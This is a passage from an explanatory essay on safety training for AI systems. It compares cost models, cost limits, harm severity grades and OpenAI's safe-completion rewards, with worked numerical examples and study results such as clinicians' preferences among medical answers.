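| −0.9 | 0.12 | 3.1 | 5.5 | 8.6 |
| −1.9 | −0.88 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| −2.9 | −1.88 | 3.1 | 1.0 | 4.1 |

The loss keeps falling as both costs fall, so training doesn't push the second response's cost above 0. The same is true of larger sets of responses if raters order them consistently and rank every safe response ahead of every unsafe one, because some assignment of costs then fits all the labels and comparisons, however many comparisons there are.

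The example also counts each label only once. In the formula from *Safe RLHF*, every comparison includes both responses' labels, so the label of a response that appears in four pairs counts four times. Even if the first cost stays at −0.9, each comparison then pulls the second up by *g*(−*C* − 0.9) and down by *g*(*C*). These are equal when −*C* − 0.9 = *C*, which gives *C* = −0.45, so the second response stays on the safe side.

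In the later rounds of training, the researchers added a small penalty for costs far from zero, which would stop the two costs in this example from falling indefinitely. With the penalty strength they used, and with the labels counted in each comparison, the costs would settle at about −5.4 and −2.5.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* also calculates a large loss for a pair that the cost model orders correctly, with costs of about −0.92 for the safe response and 2.61 for the unsafe one. But the calculation swaps the positions of the two responses in the original formula. With them in the right places, the loss from the comparison is only about 0.03.

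Real cost models do make the kind of mistake the example was meant to explain. In the first round of *Safe RLHF*, the cost model put 96% of test responses on the correct side of 0, but in the next two rounds the figure was only about 85%. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* describes a novelist who asks how a character could realistically pick a lock. The answer recommends calling a locksmith, yet the older cost model gives it a cost of 0.80. The paper also attributes such errors to words like "lock picking", which seems a better explanation. Still, a model that has to score thousands of responses from their wording can't set each cost independently, so comparisons might interfere with labels in practice.

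### A limit on the average cost

The cost model's zero becomes a limit when the assistant is trained. Ideally, training would maximise helpfulness while keeping the cost of every possible response at or below 0. This is hard to guarantee, so *Safe RLHF* limits the average cost instead.

Averaging costs lets harmless responses offset harmful ones. If nine responses have a cost of −4 and one has a cost of 6, the average is −3, which is within the limit despite the one very harmful response. Someone who thinks unsafe responses are forbidden would not accept nine harmless ones as compensation. Averaging also requires a graded scale, where the distances between costs are meaningful, and not just a ranking with a cutoff.

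The researchers set the cost limit at 0 in the first round and at −3 in the next two. By the cost model's formula, a response with a cost of −3 has about a 5% chance of an "unsafe" label. The researchers thus decided how far the assistant should stay below the zero point that the raters had determined. After three rounds, the share of harmful responses to a set of test requests had fallen from 53% to 2.5%.

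### Training with fewer kinds of judgment

To test whether the comparisons were needed, the researchers replaced the cost model with a classifier trained only to predict safety labels. Harmlessness improved much less. *BeaverTails* reports a similar result with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. GPT-4 judged the trained assistant's responses more harmless than the original assistant's 83% of the time with the full method, and 65% or 59% with the classifiers, depending on how the researchers combined the classifiers' scores.

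A likely reason is that when an assistant's responses to a request are all clearly unsafe, only the comparisons show which way to go.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* nevertheless returned to labels alone, and people preferred its assistant's responses about 60% of the time. The researchers also wrote new training data and changed how the method penalises costs above the limit, so this result doesn't show that labels work better without comparisons. They say one limitation of the method is that it doesn't measure severity.

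The labels help in a different way, by showing when the assistant is harmless enough. With a zero on the cost scale, *Safe RLHF* can put more weight on cost during training when the average cost is over the limit and less when it is under. Without a zero, developers have to choose a fixed weight. The researchers tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme ones improved helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and even the moderate ones did less well than the full method.

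The researchers also asked raters for a single overall comparison, an alternative that might satisfy a scalar consequentialist. Raters agreed with each other 62% of the time, compared with 69% for helpfulness alone and 67% for harmlessness alone. Training on these overall comparisons made the assistant clearly more helpful, but improved harmlessness much less than the full method did.

Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, combine comparisons of helpfulness with labels for safety, and use no comparisons of harmfulness. Their method sets a target for how strongly training should favour the more helpful of two responses. In its basic form, the targets are:

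| More helpful response | Less helpful response | Target |
|---|---|---|
| safe | unsafe | 1.5 |
| safe | safe | 1 |
| unsafe | unsafe | 0 |
| unsafe | safe | −0.5 |

The target for two unsafe responses is 0 whether they are equally harmful or one is far worse. Zhang and colleagues report that the method matches the safety of methods that rely heavily on human labour, with less than a tenth of the computing and human work. An assistant can evidently learn to avoid unsafe responses without learning how harmful each one is. But when it does give an unsafe response, these targets don't make a slightly harmful one more likely than a severely harmful one.

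### When clinicians choose the better answer

Some developers and evaluators ask only which response is better, without asking about harm separately, and hope that people will prefer the safer one. Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026), in *Preferred, Not Safer*, tested whether people do. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 choices between answers to medical questions without knowing which of 13 AI models had written them. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to 2 on harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities, and a rating of −1 or below counted as a failure.

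| Model | Preference score | Answers failing on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% |

These are six of the 12 models for which the study gives both figures. Across all 12, the correlation between preference and failure rate is about −0.06, so a model's popularity is almost no help in predicting how often its answers were harmful.

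However, the models didn't all get the same questions. Only some had to interpret images of heart traces, a task on which 87% of answers failed for accuracy, so a model could have a high failure rate because its questions were harder.

A fairer test compares clinicians' choices with their own harmlessness ratings. In about 5,200 comparisons where they had rated both answers, the chosen answer had the better rating 54% of the time, the same rating 42% of the time and a worse one 4% of the time. When the ratings differed, clinicians chose the answer they had rated as more harmless in about 93% of cases. This result is much less alarming than the paper's title suggests.

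Elhassan and colleagues also report that length, clarity and completeness predicted the choices slightly better (0.59 on a measure of fit) than accuracy and harmlessness did (0.55). But all the features together reached only 0.73, so the two groups overlap heavily. For example, a medical answer that omits a warning sign is incomplete and may also be dangerous.

The clinicians were choosing the better answer rather than the less harmful one, and someone might knowingly prefer a slightly riskier answer because it is much more useful. The study is therefore evidence against using overall preference to measure safety, but it doesn't show that comparisons of harmfulness would be misleading. The 4% of choices that went against the ratings can't be counted as crossovers, since they may reflect a trade-off between usefulness and harm.

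Finding that 18% of the most popular model's answers failed required a rating with a pass-fail threshold, because even perfect comparisons of harmfulness would not have shown how many answers failed.

To produce a safer ranking of the models, Elhassan and colleagues reversed any choice that went against the clinician's own rating of harmlessness or accuracy. Like the rule in *BeaverTails*, this procedure treats a conflict between two judgments as something to correct. But here the clinicians made their choices freely, so it was possible to count the conflicts before correcting them.

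### Severity grades and safe completions

Developers can also ask raters directly how serious a breach is. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) divides unsafe responses into three levels of harm. Minor harm is short-lived, and people recover from it without outside help. Moderate harm usually involves breaking the law and requires professional or government intervention. Severe harm often affects whole groups and requires a national or international response.

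Ji and colleagues trained a program to detect these levels. It distinguished safe from unsafe responses with 93% accuracy, but correctly identified only 47% of the minor harms, compared with 85% of the moderate and 64% of the severe ones. This fits the idea that cases near the line between safe and unsafe are the hardest to classify, although minor harms may have been harder to learn for other reasons too. The cost model's formula still used a two-way label, so a minor breach and a catastrophe both counted as +1, and only the comparisons could separate them.

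OpenAI's method of "safe completions", which it used to train GPT-5, puts a severity grade into the training signal itself. Earlier models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending mainly on what the user seemed to intend. As *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* explains, the new method judges the response instead. A written policy says what a response may contain, and a model scores how well the response complies. The reward is

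*r* = *h* × *s*

where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is safety, both from 0 to 1. A response that fully complies with the policy has a safety score of 1, a severe or definite violation has 0, and borderline or minor violations fall in between. So the method uses both a line and a grade.

For example, the policy allows a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use, but not practical instructions. With made-up scores, the rewards might be:

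| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a bare refusal | 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| a broad overview | 0.6 | 1 | 0.60 |
| an overview with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| working instructions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The broad overview wins here, but the third response would win with 0.63 if its extra detail raised its helpfulness to 0.9. Training therefore discourages minor violations, but enough helpfulness can outweigh them. No amount of helpfulness can make up for a safety score of 0.

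The grade is most informative near the line between permissible and impermissible. Instructions for stealing a car and instructions for building a bomb can both score 0, so the reward doesn't reflect that the bomb instructions are much worse. The grade is almost the opposite of Hurka's notion of seriousness, which is meant to distinguish between acts that are clearly wrong.

The policy also has a rule that depends on the user's intention as well as the content of the response. If a user says they want to blow up a building, the assistant should refuse to give even general information that it could give to someone else. The rule applies as soon as the intention is clear, without any estimate of how much the information would help. A single scale could also justify refusing, on the grounds that the same information is more dangerous in this person's hands, but it would require that estimate.

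OpenAI may have changed its methods since GPT-5. Other research still combines a refusal boundary with a less abrupt response. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, keeps the boundary at which an assistant refuses, but steers its refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

OpenAI tested its method on about 9,000 requests from ChatGPT users. It compared GPT-5 with an older model, o3, and compared two smaller models that differed only in their safety training. On requests from people with apparently harmful aims, GPT-5 responded safely 10 percentage points more often than o3. In a separate test with 620 requests related to biological risks, 15% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 43% of o3's. The smaller models are a better test of the method, because GPT-5 differs from o3 in many other ways. Human reviewers who didn't see OpenAI's policy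 rated a third fewer responses as clearly unsafe from the small model trained on safe completions than from the other small model.

When users were clearly seeking help with illegal acts, the smaller model trained on safe completions broke the policy slightly more often than the one trained to refuse. The researchers think the additional violations were probably less severe. The safe-completion model therefore did worse when judged by the number of forbidden responses, but might have done better when judged by total harm.
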